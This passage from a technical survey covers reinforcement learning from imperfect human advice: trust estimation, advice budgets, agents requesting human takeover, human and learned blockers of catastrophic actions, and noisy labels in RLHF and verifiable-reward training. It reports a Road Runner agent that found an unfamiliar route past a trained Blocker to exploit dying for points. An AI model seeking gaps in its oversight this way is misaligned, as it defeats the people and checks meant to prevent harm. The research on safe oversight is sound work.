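After its first successful run, for example, the cleaning robot rated the correct first move, up, below the untried move right, into the stairwell. Those estimates make an advisor who says "up" look mistaken and one who says "right" look reliable.

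It is safer to judge advisors by the rewards that follow their advice. *Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning* (2021) does this in a separate phase before the main training. In the game Pommerman, it evaluated four advisors of decreasing quality and used the results to make the agent listen more to the good advisors and little or not at all to the bad ones. But the extra phase takes time, and a person's accuracy may change after it ends.

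### Trust that depends on the state

A single trust level per advisor is too simple for someone who understands only part of the task. Scherf and colleagues therefore calculate trust separately for each state and recommended action. Their program first checks whether the advisor is consistent. If the advisor gave the same recommendation n times out of the last N in that state, the consistency score is

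max(0, (n/N − 0.5) / 0.5)

Nine matching answers out of ten give a score of 0.8, and five or fewer give zero.

The program also scores each recommended action. It records the highest total reward from any run that included the action, then rescales these records so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. For the cleaning robot, advice that leads to the best route has a record of 6 points, advice that causes a detour has 4, and advice to go down from C2 has −103, so their scores are 1, 0.98 and 0. The method clearly identifies the fatal advice, but the −103 from the fall stretches the scale so much that the detour scores almost as high as the best route.

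A third score reflects signs of hesitation, such as slow answers. The agent's trust in that advice is the lowest of the three scores. The agent also has confidence in its own policy, which rises over time. It rejects advice with a probability equal to this confidence or to one minus its trust, whichever is higher.

Scherf and colleagues first tested the method in a grid where a simulated advisor was wrong in only one square. When the wrong advice varied, an agent that judged advice by its consistency and results learned faster than both an unaided agent and one whose trust in advice simply declined over time. When the advisor always gave the same wrong answer, the agent using the method did no better than the one with declining trust, and both learned more slowly than the unaided agent.

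Adding simulated hesitation solved this problem when the advisor hesitated over almost all of their wrong advice. When the advisor seemed certain about half of it, the agent was again slower than an unaided one. Real advisors with a false belief often seem certain, as the people who sorted objects by colour did.

The method did work with advice recorded from the 28 people in that sorting experiment. The agent used their advice for the first eight episodes and learned significantly faster than one with declining trust, even without the hesitation score. This may be because the robot sensed weight but not colour. People who consistently sorted by colour would recommend different boxes for objects that looked identical to the robot, so their false belief appeared as inconsistent advice.

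Estimating trust for each state also takes much more evidence than estimating it for each person. Ten answers give some evidence of a person's overall accuracy, but if they are spread over ten states, they give almost none about that person's accuracy in any one state. *Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback* (2019) estimates a trainer's accuracy for each action in each state, then combines the results into one figure per trainer. The single figure makes better use of sparse feedback, but it hides the situations in which a generally good trainer is wrong.

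### Comparing several advisors

An agent with several advisors can also compare them while it learns. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) extended Advise to do this, so the designer does not have to supply each trainer's accuracy. *Multi-trainer Interactive Reinforcement Learning System* (2022) gives each trainer a trust score between 0 and 1 and updates it with positive or negative evidence after each piece of feedback. It also tracks uncertainty, which starts at 1 and falls as evidence accumulates, to distinguish a new trainer from one with a long, mixed record.

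Erskine and colleagues tested how much such estimates help in Pac-Man. One agent always assumed that its trainer was 80% accurate, while another estimated the accuracy. The trainer's true accuracy was 80%, 60%, 40% or 20%. The agent with the fixed assumption got the best result when the assumption was correct, but did poorly whenever it was wrong. The agent that estimated accuracy did well at all four levels. If a designer can measure accuracy in advance, the agent does not have to use feedback to estimate it.

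Immature estimates can still distort their method because it starts from the agent's current policy when deciding which actions are best. A trainer who shares the agent's mistakes can therefore look more accurate than one who corrects them.

### Should an agent ever do the opposite of what it hears?

Reversing the answers of a yes/no advisor who is right 20% of the time would make them 80% accurate. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, built a method that can do this. Advisors compare pairs of behaviours, and the program learns both a reward function and a trust value α for each advisor. It assumes that the advisor prefers the first behaviour with probability

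1 / (1 + e^(−αΔR))

where ΔR is the first behaviour's reward minus the second's. A positive α means that the program follows the advisor, zero means that it ignores them, and a negative value means that it reverses their answers.

The formula depends only on the product of α and ΔR, so changing the sign of both leaves every prediction the same. The comparisons therefore cannot show whether an advisor is honest about one goal or dishonest about the opposite goal. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by starting with equal trust in everyone and a reward of zero for every behaviour, which lets the majority decide the direction. In simulations, they compared this starting point with a large random reward function. The table shows how often the program learned the correct direction in 200 runs.

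| Advisors | Start from zero | Start from random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

When three of the four advisors gave reversed answers, the program that started from zero trusted those three and reversed the answers of the only reliable one. In tests with ten advisors, it was correct about 99% of the time when reliable advisors outnumbered reversed ones, and close to chance when there were equal numbers of each.

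An agent that also receives a reward from its task can use that reward to check independently whether an advisor's advice tends to be right or wrong. It still needs enough evidence before it reverses anyone's advice, meaning that it does the opposite of what they say. If an advisor is right on 6 of 20 test questions, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy is about 10% to 50%, so they may be guessing. If they are right on 15 of 50, the interval is 17% to 43%, and reversal starts to look reasonable. The agent needs this evidence because wrongly reversing "don't go down the stairs" could destroy a robot, while ignoring the advisor wastes some information.

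Reversal is also less useful for action advice. If an advisor always names a wrong move, the robot can rule out one of its four moves but still has three to choose from. People who are often wrong are also rarely wrong all the time. When Hosseini and colleagues simulated an advisor who reversed only a quarter or half of their answers, the program gave that advisor's answers little weight instead of reversing them.

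The people who sorted objects by colour were not consistently wrong either. Colour did not determine the correct box, so choosing the opposite box would probably have been no better than following their advice. Reversing everything they said would also have spoiled their advice about picking objects up, which was mostly good. The robot did better by discounting their advice where it was unreliable and using the rest.

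## Deciding when the agent asks and when a person steps in

An advisor may be able to comment on only a few of an agent's moves, and advice helps far more on some moves than on others. A designer can therefore choose a rule for how to use the advisor's time. The advisor can decide when to speak, the agent can decide when to ask, or a person can take over the controls.

### Rules for spending a small budget

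Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, gave a teacher a fixed number of chances to advise a student and compared several rules for using them. With *early advising*, the teacher advises in every state until the budget runs out, because a beginner knows least. With *importance advising*, the teacher saves its advice for states where the choice of action matters. The importance of a state is

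I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

A state's importance is the gap between the teacher's Q-values for the best and worst actions, and the teacher gives advice only if this gap reaches a chosen threshold. With *mistake correcting*, the student announces its next action, and the teacher gives advice only if the action is wrong and the state is important enough. With *predictive advising*, the student doesn't announce its action, so the teacher predicts it from the student's past behavior.

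An agent can also ask for help when it is unsure what to do. These rules can all pick different moments. Suppose the cleaning robot has had some training, and its advisor can speak once during the next run. The table shows the squares on the best route. The expected loss is the average number of points the robot would lose by choosing its own move in that square and playing perfectly afterwards, if the other three moves are equally likely.

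| Square | Importance | Robot's likeliest move | Expected loss | Rule that spends the advice here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 103 | up, 90% (correct) | 3.5 | Early advising |
| A2 | 2.8 | right, 30% (correct) | 1.6 | Asking when unsure |
| B2 | 106 | right, 80% (correct) | 7.5 | Importance advising, threshold 105 |
| C2 | 108 | down, 70% (wrong) | 76 | Mistake correcting |
| D2 | 3.8 | down, 90% (correct) | 0.3 | None |

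Importance advising uses up the budget at B2, where the robot was about to make the correct move anyway. Asking when unsure uses it up at A2, where even the worst move loses less than 3 points. Only mistake correcting keeps the robot out of the stairwell at C2, where it is fairly confident in the wrong move.

Torrey and Taylor found a similar order when trained agents taught beginners. In Pac-Man, the teacher could give advice 1,000 times, about half the number of moves in one well-played game. Mistake correcting beat importance advising in every Pac-Man test. Importance advising did slightly better than early advising, but the researchers tried ten thresholds for each teacher and reported the best, an advantage early advising did not have.

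The best pace depended on the student. Early advice greatly helped students with a simple description of the game, but it did not significantly help those with a richer description, who could eventually score much higher. These students did best when the teacher spread its advice over many games, about 20 with importance advising and 100 with mistake correcting.

Predictive advising worked when the teacher's predictions were accurate. In most of the Pac-Man tests, the teacher predicted about 80% or more of the student's moves, and predictive advising beat importance advising. When accuracy fell to 61%, predictive advising did slightly worse. In mountain car, the teacher predicted only about half of the moves, and predictive advising was no better than early advising in three of four tests.

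The student's initial Q-values also affect how much it gains from advice. If they are too high, the student tries every untested action before it repeats an advised one. Torrey and Taylor therefore started their students with low values.

Their budget counts pieces of advice but not the time spent watching. A person who corrects mistakes has to check every announced move, even those that need no comment. The teachers in these experiments were programs that never got tired, and Torrey and Taylor did not study human error. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas, 2017) looked more closely at what makes a good teacher for Pac-Man on a limited budget. It found that judging a teacher requires looking at both its average score and how much its scores vary relative to that average.

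### Asking when the answer could change the choice

If the agent decides when to ask, the advisor does not have to watch. Whether a question is worthwhile depends on the advisor's accuracy as well as the agent's doubt. Suppose an agent has two possible actions and believes with probability p that its favourite is the better one. It can ask an advisor who names the better action with probability C. If C is greater than p, the agent should follow the answer, and its chance of choosing well rises from p to C. If C is smaller, it should keep its favourite whatever the advisor says. One question is therefore worth

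max(0, C − p) × I(s)

points, before subtracting the cost of the advisor's time.

If an agent is 60% sure and its advisor is 80% accurate, a question is worth about 22 points at C2, where the importance is 108, but only 0.6 points at A2, where the importance is 2.8. An agent that is already 85% sure gains nothing from a single answer from this advisor, however dangerous the square, because the answer cannot change its choice. It needs a more accurate advisor or several independent answers.

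A beginner does not know how important a state is, and its confidence may be misplaced. Most methods therefore use a simpler measure of doubt. Erskine and colleagues look at the probability p that each action the agent took was the best one available. The usual measure of uncertainty for a yes/no question peaks at p = 50%, but a robot with four moves and no idea which is best gives each of them 25%. They therefore rescale the probability first:

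p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)/(N − 1))

where N is the number of actions. With four moves, a p of 25% becomes a p′ of 50%, which gives the maximum uncertainty of 1 bit. A p of 70% becomes 87.5%, or 0.54 bits. After each run, the agent asks about the actions with the highest uncertainty.

The benefit of asking about uncertain actions rather than random ones depended on the task. On an open Frozen Lake map with many safe routes, agents that asked about uncertain actions collected about 6% more reward over training. On the map with the most bottlenecks, where every successful route passes through a few particular squares, they collected 38% more. On an open map, an agent may be unsure because several actions are equally good, and then the answer hardly matters.

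A few well-chosen questions can improve what an agent learns. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, an agent could ask only three questions in Kangaroo and five in Seaquest. After each round of training, it played a test game, picked the state in which its policy spread probability most evenly over the actions, and asked an expert what to do there. In a version of Kangaroo with a hostile monkey, agents learned one of four reference rules whether they had no advice or received a general rule before training. Agents that asked questions learned three, or all four if the expert also explained which features of the state mattered. The advantage may come partly from the content of the advice, since the rule given before training was about ladders, not the monkey.

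Both methods ask after the run is over, so the advisor can answer at a convenient time. This is fine in a simulator, but a real robot beside a stairwell needs the answer before it moves.

### Agents that request a takeover

A person can prevent damage on the spot by taking control. In some training methods, the person watches the agent throughout and decides when to take over. In others, the agent or a separate monitoring program asks the person to take over. *EnsembleDAgger* (2019) requests a takeover when uncertainty about the right action is high. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) learns to estimate how likely the agent is to reach its goal and requests a takeover when the estimate falls below a threshold.

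Xue, An and Yan show in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* how such triggers can fail. In a driving simulator, the uncertainty-based method was unlikely to ask for help while the car was pointing in a dangerous direction. After a few visits to a dangerous place, an agent can become certain of what to do there and still be wrong. Another method learned when to ask by imitating the timing of past human interventions. It asked for help when the car was safe, probably because people had been overcautious near hazards.

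Their own system, AGSA, trains a separate gating agent to make the request. The gating agent estimates the long-term value of calling a person and of letting the learner continue, and calls the person if that value is higher. The person then does three things:

1. They say whether the request came at a good moment.
2. They control the vehicle or robot for a fixed number of steps.
3. They say whether this stretch of control went better than the previous one.

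The gating agent learns from both judgments. The learning agent gets a reward of −1 for the action just before each request and zero for its other actions. It does not copy the person's driving, so it does not directly learn a clumsy driver's bad habits.

Xue and colleagues tested this with students who had little or no experience with the driving simulator, and added random delays to the controls. Training took 20,000 steps with each method in the table.

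| Method | Who decides when the person takes over | Steps that involved a person | Successful test drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | The person | 20,000 | 17% |
| RLIF | The person | 20,000 | 19% |
| EnsembleDAgger | The system, when uncertain | 17,300 | 0% |
| Failure detection | The system, imitating past interventions | 9,400 | 0% |
| BCVA | The system, when the estimated value is low | 12,900 | 6% |
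| AGSA | The trained gating agent | 7,900 | 40% |

AGSA needed the least human involvement and produced the best driver, though a 40% success rate is far from safe. Its agents also had more safety violations per test drive than RLIF's (5.8 compared with 3.9). Participants rated the concentration AGSA required at 1.6 out of 5, compared with 4.5 or more for the two methods that needed constant watching. The researchers counted steps instead of separate requests, so the results do not show how often AGSA interrupted people, and frequent short interruptions can be as tiring as a few long ones.

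The design also needs people to judge accurately rather than drive well. Xue and colleagues assume that people who drive badly can still judge a request or compare two stretches of driving correctly. That is plausible when people have time to think, but in the mountain-car trial, novices who had half a second to judge an action were right only about half the time. A designer should therefore measure the accuracy of these judgments too.

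### Asking for help to avoid irreversible mistakes

None of these experiments guarantees that an agent will ask before it does something disastrous. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) worked out when such a guarantee is possible. In their model, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities over all T steps. The product matters because small risks add up. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 steps.

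The agent's *regret* is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. Plaut and colleagues want the total regret to shrink towards zero as T grows, and the share of steps on which the agent asks to shrink towards zero as well. They make three main assumptions:

- The mentor follows a fixed policy and answers every question.
- What the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If two situations are a distance D apart, using the mentor's action from one in the other changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L × D, where L is a constant (not the advisor's availability).
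- The mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes.

Plaut and colleagues prove that without the last assumption, any agent that asks on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. In their proof, situations fall into many small groups, and the correct action in one group gives no information about the others. The agent never asks about most groups, so it has to guess in them. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but the agent makes so many that a catastrophe becomes nearly certain.

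When the assumptions hold, a fairly simple algorithm works. The agent keeps a weight for each policy that the mentor might be following, and reduces the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor's answers. It occasionally asks the mentor at random to keep these weights accurate. Otherwise, it picks a policy according to the weights and checks whether the mentor has ever recommended that policy's action in a similar situation. It takes the action if so, and asks the mentor if not. The weights keep mistakes rare, and the similarity check keeps each mistake from being too dangerous.

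The guarantee gives little indication of how soon the agent can work alone. If n numbers describe each situation, the upper bound on the share of steps in which the agent asks for help falls roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(4n + 2)), where T is the number of steps. Leaving out constants and slower-growing factors, that is 10% after a million steps if n = 1, but 72% if n = 10. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* also covers the rewards an agent earns along the way, and its algorithm lowers these figures to about 3% and 53%. An agent that sees the world through a camera would need far more than ten numbers, unless a compact description captured everything relevant to safety.

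The guarantee also depends on how safe the mentor is. If the mentor is 99.99% safe at each step, their chance of getting through 10,000 steps is 37%, and an agent with no regret does no better. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to build an application if no available mentor is almost always safe. A mentor who makes random slips breaks the assumption that the mentor's policy is fixed, and the agent may then reuse one wrong answer in every similar situation.

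### When the person sees something the agent cannot

Plaut and colleagues' agent needs less and less help because the mentor's action depends only on what the agent can also see. *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) studies the case where the person has information the agent lacks. In its example, a physician decides at each visit whether to give a patient a drug. The best choice depends on the patient's hormone level, mood and wealth. An automated agent sees only the hormone level, because the hospital withholds the rest for privacy.

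In their simulation, the agent knew exactly how treatments affected patients on average but did no better than choosing at random, and the physician did worse. But an agent that saw the hormone level and the physician's intended treatment did better than either of them alone.

This is possible because the physician's choice reveals something about facts the agent can't see. Suppose a drug helps half of all patients and harms the other half, and only the physician can see the signs that distinguish the two groups. The physician misreads these signs and chooses correctly for 30% of patients. An agent that ignores the physician is right half the time, but one that has learned how the physician errs can do the opposite and be right 70% of the time.

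This agent treats each recommendation as part of the state and learns from rewards what it means in each situation, rather than deciding in advance to reverse someone's advice. The cleaning robot, for example, would have separate Q-values for "at C2 and the advisor says right" and "at C2 and the advisor says down". With nine squares, four possible recommendations and four moves, it would need 144 Q-values instead of 36, so it would learn more slowly.

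Zhang and Bareinboim prove that the best policy that takes the person's intended action into account is never worse than the best one that ignores it. They also prove that the two policies perform equally well if the person's decisions depend only on things the agent also observes, in which case the agent can safely drop the advice. A designer can therefore ask what the advisor sees, hears or knows that the agent's sensors miss. If there is nothing, advice loses its value as the agent learns. Otherwise, some of the advice budget should last as long as the agent is in use.

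Adding the current recommendation to the state is not always enough. If the hidden facts also affect what the agent observes at that visit, the agent may need to remember earlier recommendations. The physician must also keep judging independently, because the agent can't learn anything about the patient from choices that copy its own suggestions.

### Blocking catastrophes until a program can take over

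An agent that learns by trial and error doesn't know that an action is fatal until it has tried it, so asking a person may not be enough. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person watch the agent from the start and block catastrophic actions. The person replaced each blocked action with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty for proposing the blocked one. The researchers recorded every action and whether the person had blocked it, then used these records to train a classifier, called the Blocker, to make the same decisions. The Blocker then took over from the person for the rest of training.

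The researchers tested this on three Atari games, with about four and a half hours of human oversight in each. They did the blocking themselves and chose catastrophes that a player could avoid at the last moment.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own barriers | No catastrophes |
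| Road Runner | The agent dies on the first level | Deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame |

Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. Large penalties without blocking reduced that number, but never to zero. In Pong, the catastrophes continued because the agent kept forgetting what it had learned. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%. It stopped attempting catastrophic actions completely only when the researchers switched off both learning and random choice of actions. An agent that keeps learning therefore needs a Blocker even after a long safe period.

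The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe by other agents, including one trained to seek them out. In Road Runner, however, the first version eventually failed. Agents in this game can earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level. The Blocker prevented this at first, but after 16 million frames the agent found a new way to do it, by running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. The Blocker did not classify this as dangerous, probably because the position looked so different from its training examples. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight.

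The researchers then looked for mistakes in the Blocker's 20,000 training labels. After 20 minutes of corrections and another round of training, the death rate was 20 times lower. A few wrong labels can do damage far out of proportion to their number when an agent searches for gaps in its supervision.

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time required as

C = t × ρ × N

Here C is the total time, not accuracy. The person takes t seconds to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations per catastrophic example. In Pong, a person needed 0.8 seconds per observation, the Blocker needed 120 examples, and one in 166 observations was catastrophic:

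0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or 4.4 hours

After the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, only about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic. Collecting the same 120 examples from this agent would take about 110 days of watching around the clock. A safer agent is harder to learn from because the person spends nearly all their time watching harmless actions. Saunders and colleagues estimate that in Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms, a person would have to watch for at least a year before the agent had encountered every ledge it could fall from.

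They suggest either letting the agent look for catastrophes early in training, while a person is there to block them, or calling the person only when the agent is near danger or somewhere new. With the second option, the program that decides when to call the person must never miss a new kind of catastrophe, which brings back the problem of recognising unfamiliar situations.

### When nobody answers

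An agent that depends on asking also needs a rule for what to do when no one answers. If the task can pause, the agent can wait. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a program could block any action that might lead somewhere unfamiliar and let a person judge it later. But waiting is sometimes dangerous, as when a car stops in a motorway lane.

An agent with a safe default can fall back on it. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, the default is to abstain, which teaches the agent nothing. The agent starts with a policy that works well in familiar situations, and the paper assumes that the reward for acting changes by at most a fixed amount, L, per unit of distance between situations. If acting earns 1 point in a familiar situation and L is 2, then at a distance of 3 it could lose at most 5 points. The agent can therefore act where the possible loss is tolerable, learn from the results, and abstain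 in more distant situations. The paper also proves that if every situation the agent meets is far from any familiar one, it has no safe way to learn and can only keep abstaining.

The agent can also take an action that it can undo or that leads away from danger. Suppose the cleaning robot is at C2 and nobody answers its question. Moving right is worth 8 points, and moving down is worth −100. Moving up is worth about 4.6, and from there the robot can reach the dock without passing another square next to the stairwell. The detour gives up 3.4 points compared with moving right, but it avoids a possible loss of 108, so it is better if the robot would otherwise have more than about a 3% chance (3.4/108) of moving down. Claude Code can likewise look for a safer route when its automated check blocks an action.

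An advisor who says nothing after an action may approve of it or may have left. Treating silence as approval helped the Pac-Man agents taught by volunteers, but the meaning of silence depends on which moves people comment on. Suppose a watching advisor comments on 60% of bad moves and 30% of good ones. Silence then multiplies the odds that a move was good by 0.7/0.4 = 1.75. If the advisor watches only half the time, the factor drops to about 1.2. If the advisor watches a tenth of the time, it drops to 1.03, and silence is almost no evidence.

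When an advisor mainly gives praise, silence suggests that the move was bad. If the advisor comments on 60% of good moves and 30% of bad ones, silence while they are watching cuts the odds that the move was good by more than 40%. A designer can estimate both rates in a trial with known answers and ask the advisor to press a key from time to time to confirm that they are still there. Without that confirmation, the agent should not treat silence as feedback. It should never treat an unanswered request as permission to do something it cannot undo.

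## Training language models on judgments that are sometimes wrong

Developers of language models collect human judgments in bulk and may train on them long after the people who gave them have left. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model, making the chosen answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, which developers often use for mathematics and code, an automatic check passes or fails each answer. People still write many of the reference answers and tests that the check uses, so their mistakes produce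 wrong scores.

### How random errors weaken the signal

Suppose a careful rater would prefer answer A to answer B with probability P, and random mistakes reverse a fraction e of the recorded choices. The data then favour A with probability

e + (1 − 2e) × P

With P = 90% and e = 20%, A wins 74% of the recorded comparisons. The model still learns to prefer A, but it underestimates the strength of the preference. In a standard reward model, the gap between the two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds, which here shrinks from 2.2 to 1.05. The noise model in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) requires e to be below 50%. At 50%, each answer is expected to win half the recorded comparisons, whatever P is, and above 50% the labels favour the worse answer. The factor 1 − 2e equals the edge, 2C − 1, that determines how many labels a majority vote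 needs.

A pass/fail checker has two error rates. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that it passes, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it passes. If the model answers correctly with probability s, its expected score is

FPR + (TPR − FPR) × s

If a checker has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 20%, a model that improves from 30% to 60% correct sees its average score rise from 41% to 62%, so a real gain of 30 points is measured as 21. The measured gain is the real gain multiplied by TPR − FPR, here 0.7, which is known as Youden's index, J. The constant term in the average score, here the FPR of 20%, matters little in the most common training method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

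Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how J affects this kind of training. When J is positive, the share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero, and noise only slows the process. The model drifts when J is zero and loses what it had learned when J is negative. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python code and found that the direction of learning changed at J = 0, as predicted.

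### How much noise is harmless?

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and reversed all the test results for a random share of the answer groups. The model scored 89.0% when no results were reversed. Its score was less than 1 point lower with up to 20% of groups reversed, 2.0 points lower at 30%, and much lower at 40%. But the evaluation used only 90 problems, and the 95% interval at 20% includes a loss of 2.9 points.

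Reversing whole groups is also a mild form of noise. It sometimes trains the model in the wrong direction, but it keeps the good and bad answers within a group separate. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of individual answers instead, 10% noise lowered the best score by 3.6 points, compared with 0.9 points when they reversed whole groups.

By contrast, Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found no harmless level of noise once they removed correct answers that had been mislabeled as wrong. Earlier researchers had reported that models learned well from reference answers that were all wrong, but when Zhu and Kang rechecked one such data set, 16.4% of its "wrong" answers were right. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, measured larger losses with small models on GSM8K, a set of school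 mathematics problems. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) tested the two kinds of checker error separately.

| Model and task | Error added | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, Python problems | 20% of groups reversed | less than 1 |
| | 30% of groups reversed | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 10% of reference answers wrong | 1.5 |
| | All reference answers wrong | 9.8 |
| 1.5-billion-parameter model, six benchmarks | 10% of correct answers failed | 0.6 |
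| | 10% of wrong answers passed | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 10% of wrong answers passed, 20% of correct ones failed | 4.9 |
| | 30% of wrong answers passed, 40% of correct ones failed | 12.1 |

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and attributed much of the disagreement to differences in the kind of error. Random reversals tend to cancel out, while a wrong reference answer stays wrong every time. The wrong reference answers in Zhu and Kang's study also came from the model itself, so it already tended to give them. The model received 149% more reward on these answers than on correct ones, and its mistakes became more entrenched.

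That cannot be the whole explanation. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) also replaced correct answers with the model's own most common wrong ones, yet with up to 30% of answers wrong, most of their models stayed close to the result from training on correct answers. Part of the dispute may be about what counts as close, since a loss of 2 or 3 points is easy to overlook on a graph but matters to a developer. The effect also depended on the model and the subject. Qwen models tolerated 70% wrong answers in mathematics and science, where their earlier training was strong, but got worse at 50% on graph problems. Llama models got worse at 50% in mathematics and science. Llama learned the wrong mathematics answers almost as fast as the right ones, which suggests that it was memorising them. A Llama model that first received extra mathematics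 training and worked examples of reasoning could learn even with 70% of the answers wrong.

Studies also disagree about whether longer training makes up for noise. Rad and colleagues' analysis implies that it does. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this with two small Qwen models on GSM8K, and the gap in accuracy remained after a substantial increase in computation. El Mansouri and colleagues' mathematics may explain why. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Noise weakens the push to improve but not the penalty, so the two balance at a lower accuracy, however long training lasts.

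A good result with noisy scores also doesn't prove that the model learned from them. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), coin-toss rewards raised an OLMo-2 model's accuracy in mathematics from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, apparently by bringing out abilities it already had. But *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes experiments in which random rewards did not help consistently or even did harm. To find out how much a set of judgments helps, a developer should therefore compare training on it with training on random scores as well as on correct ones.

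Real human data can contain many errors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the usual share of reversed preferences at 5% to 20%. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a data set for turning questions into database queries and corrected 62% of them. Models trained on the corrected examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate than models trained on the originals.

Noise does little harm when the labels add little anyway. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) used extra labels for which of two preferences was stronger, and reversed 10%, 30% or 50% of them. The trained model became worse at judging how strong a preference was, but its accuracy at picking the better answer barely changed, even at 50%, where the extra labels contained no information.

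### Correcting for errors

If a developer knows the share e of reversed preferences, they can correct the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Let L(A over B) be the usual DPO loss when the data say that A is better. A version called Robust DPO uses

[(1 − e) × L(A over B) − e × L(B over A)] / (1 − 2e)

At e = 20%, this multiplies the loss for the recorded preference by 1.33 and subtracts a third of the loss for the opposite preference. Averaged over many comparisons, the effects of the reversed labels cancel out, and the result equals the loss on clean data.

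El Mansouri and colleagues correct pass/fail scores in a similar way:

corrected score = (score − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 20%, a pass counts as 1.14 and a fail as −0.29, so correct answers average 1 and wrong ones average 0. But training compares each answer with its group's average, which removes the constant, so the correction only divides the signal by 0.7. This strengthens the signal relative to the penalty for changing the model, but it doesn't identify which scores were wrong, and it magnifies chance fluctuations by the same factor. If the algorithm also divides each group's scores by their spread, as GRPO normally does, the correction has no effect unless the developer adjusts that step.

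In the noisiest case in the table, the method raised accuracy from 62.2% to 68.3%, recovering about half of the loss from the 74.3% reached without noise. Using it requires knowing both error rates in advance. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated them for two real reward models by setting aside a fifth of GSM8K, about 1,500 questions with known answers, and making half of the answers wrong. With one of these reward models, the correction raised a small Llama model's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%. Gupta and Joshi describe a variant by Cai and colleagues that requires only the share of correct answers the checker rejects, which a developer can estimate by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a second checker.

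These corrections work when errors are of the kind they assume. Zhu and Kang found no consistent improvement from Cai and colleagues' method, even when they gave it the true error rates, because the errors depended on the question. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that the corrections assume a checker makes independent errors on answers to the same question. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between failures within groups of eight answers. At that correlation, eight checks carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones, though some of the correlation may only reflect the question's difficulty.

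In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) let the chance of a reversed preference vary between pairs and learn that chance from each pair's features. The developer needs features that predict when people make mistakes, but doesn't have to supply one flip rate for the whole data set.

Filtering looks for individual labels that are wrong. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the human preferences that a trained model disagreed with, which affected 25% of one data set and 20% of another. DPO models trained on the edited labels did better than those trained on the originals, so the edits probably fixed more errors than they introduced. The method requires a model that is already right more often than the people whose labels it reverses. It may also erase genuine but unusual preferences, because they look like errors.

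A developer can also pay several people to judge each pair. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. But the same budget would buy single judgments on three times as many pairs. Since the value of a label grows roughly with the square of 1 − 2e, where e is the error rate, 3,000 single judgments are worth about 1,080 perfect ones, while 1,000 majority labels are worth about 630. Single judgments are therefore a better use of the budget when errors are random and new pairs are plentiful. The main reason to have raters overlap is to learn who is accurate, so that better raters can count for more. This requires raters who don't share the same mistakes, and either some known answers or enough overlap for the Dawid-Skene method.

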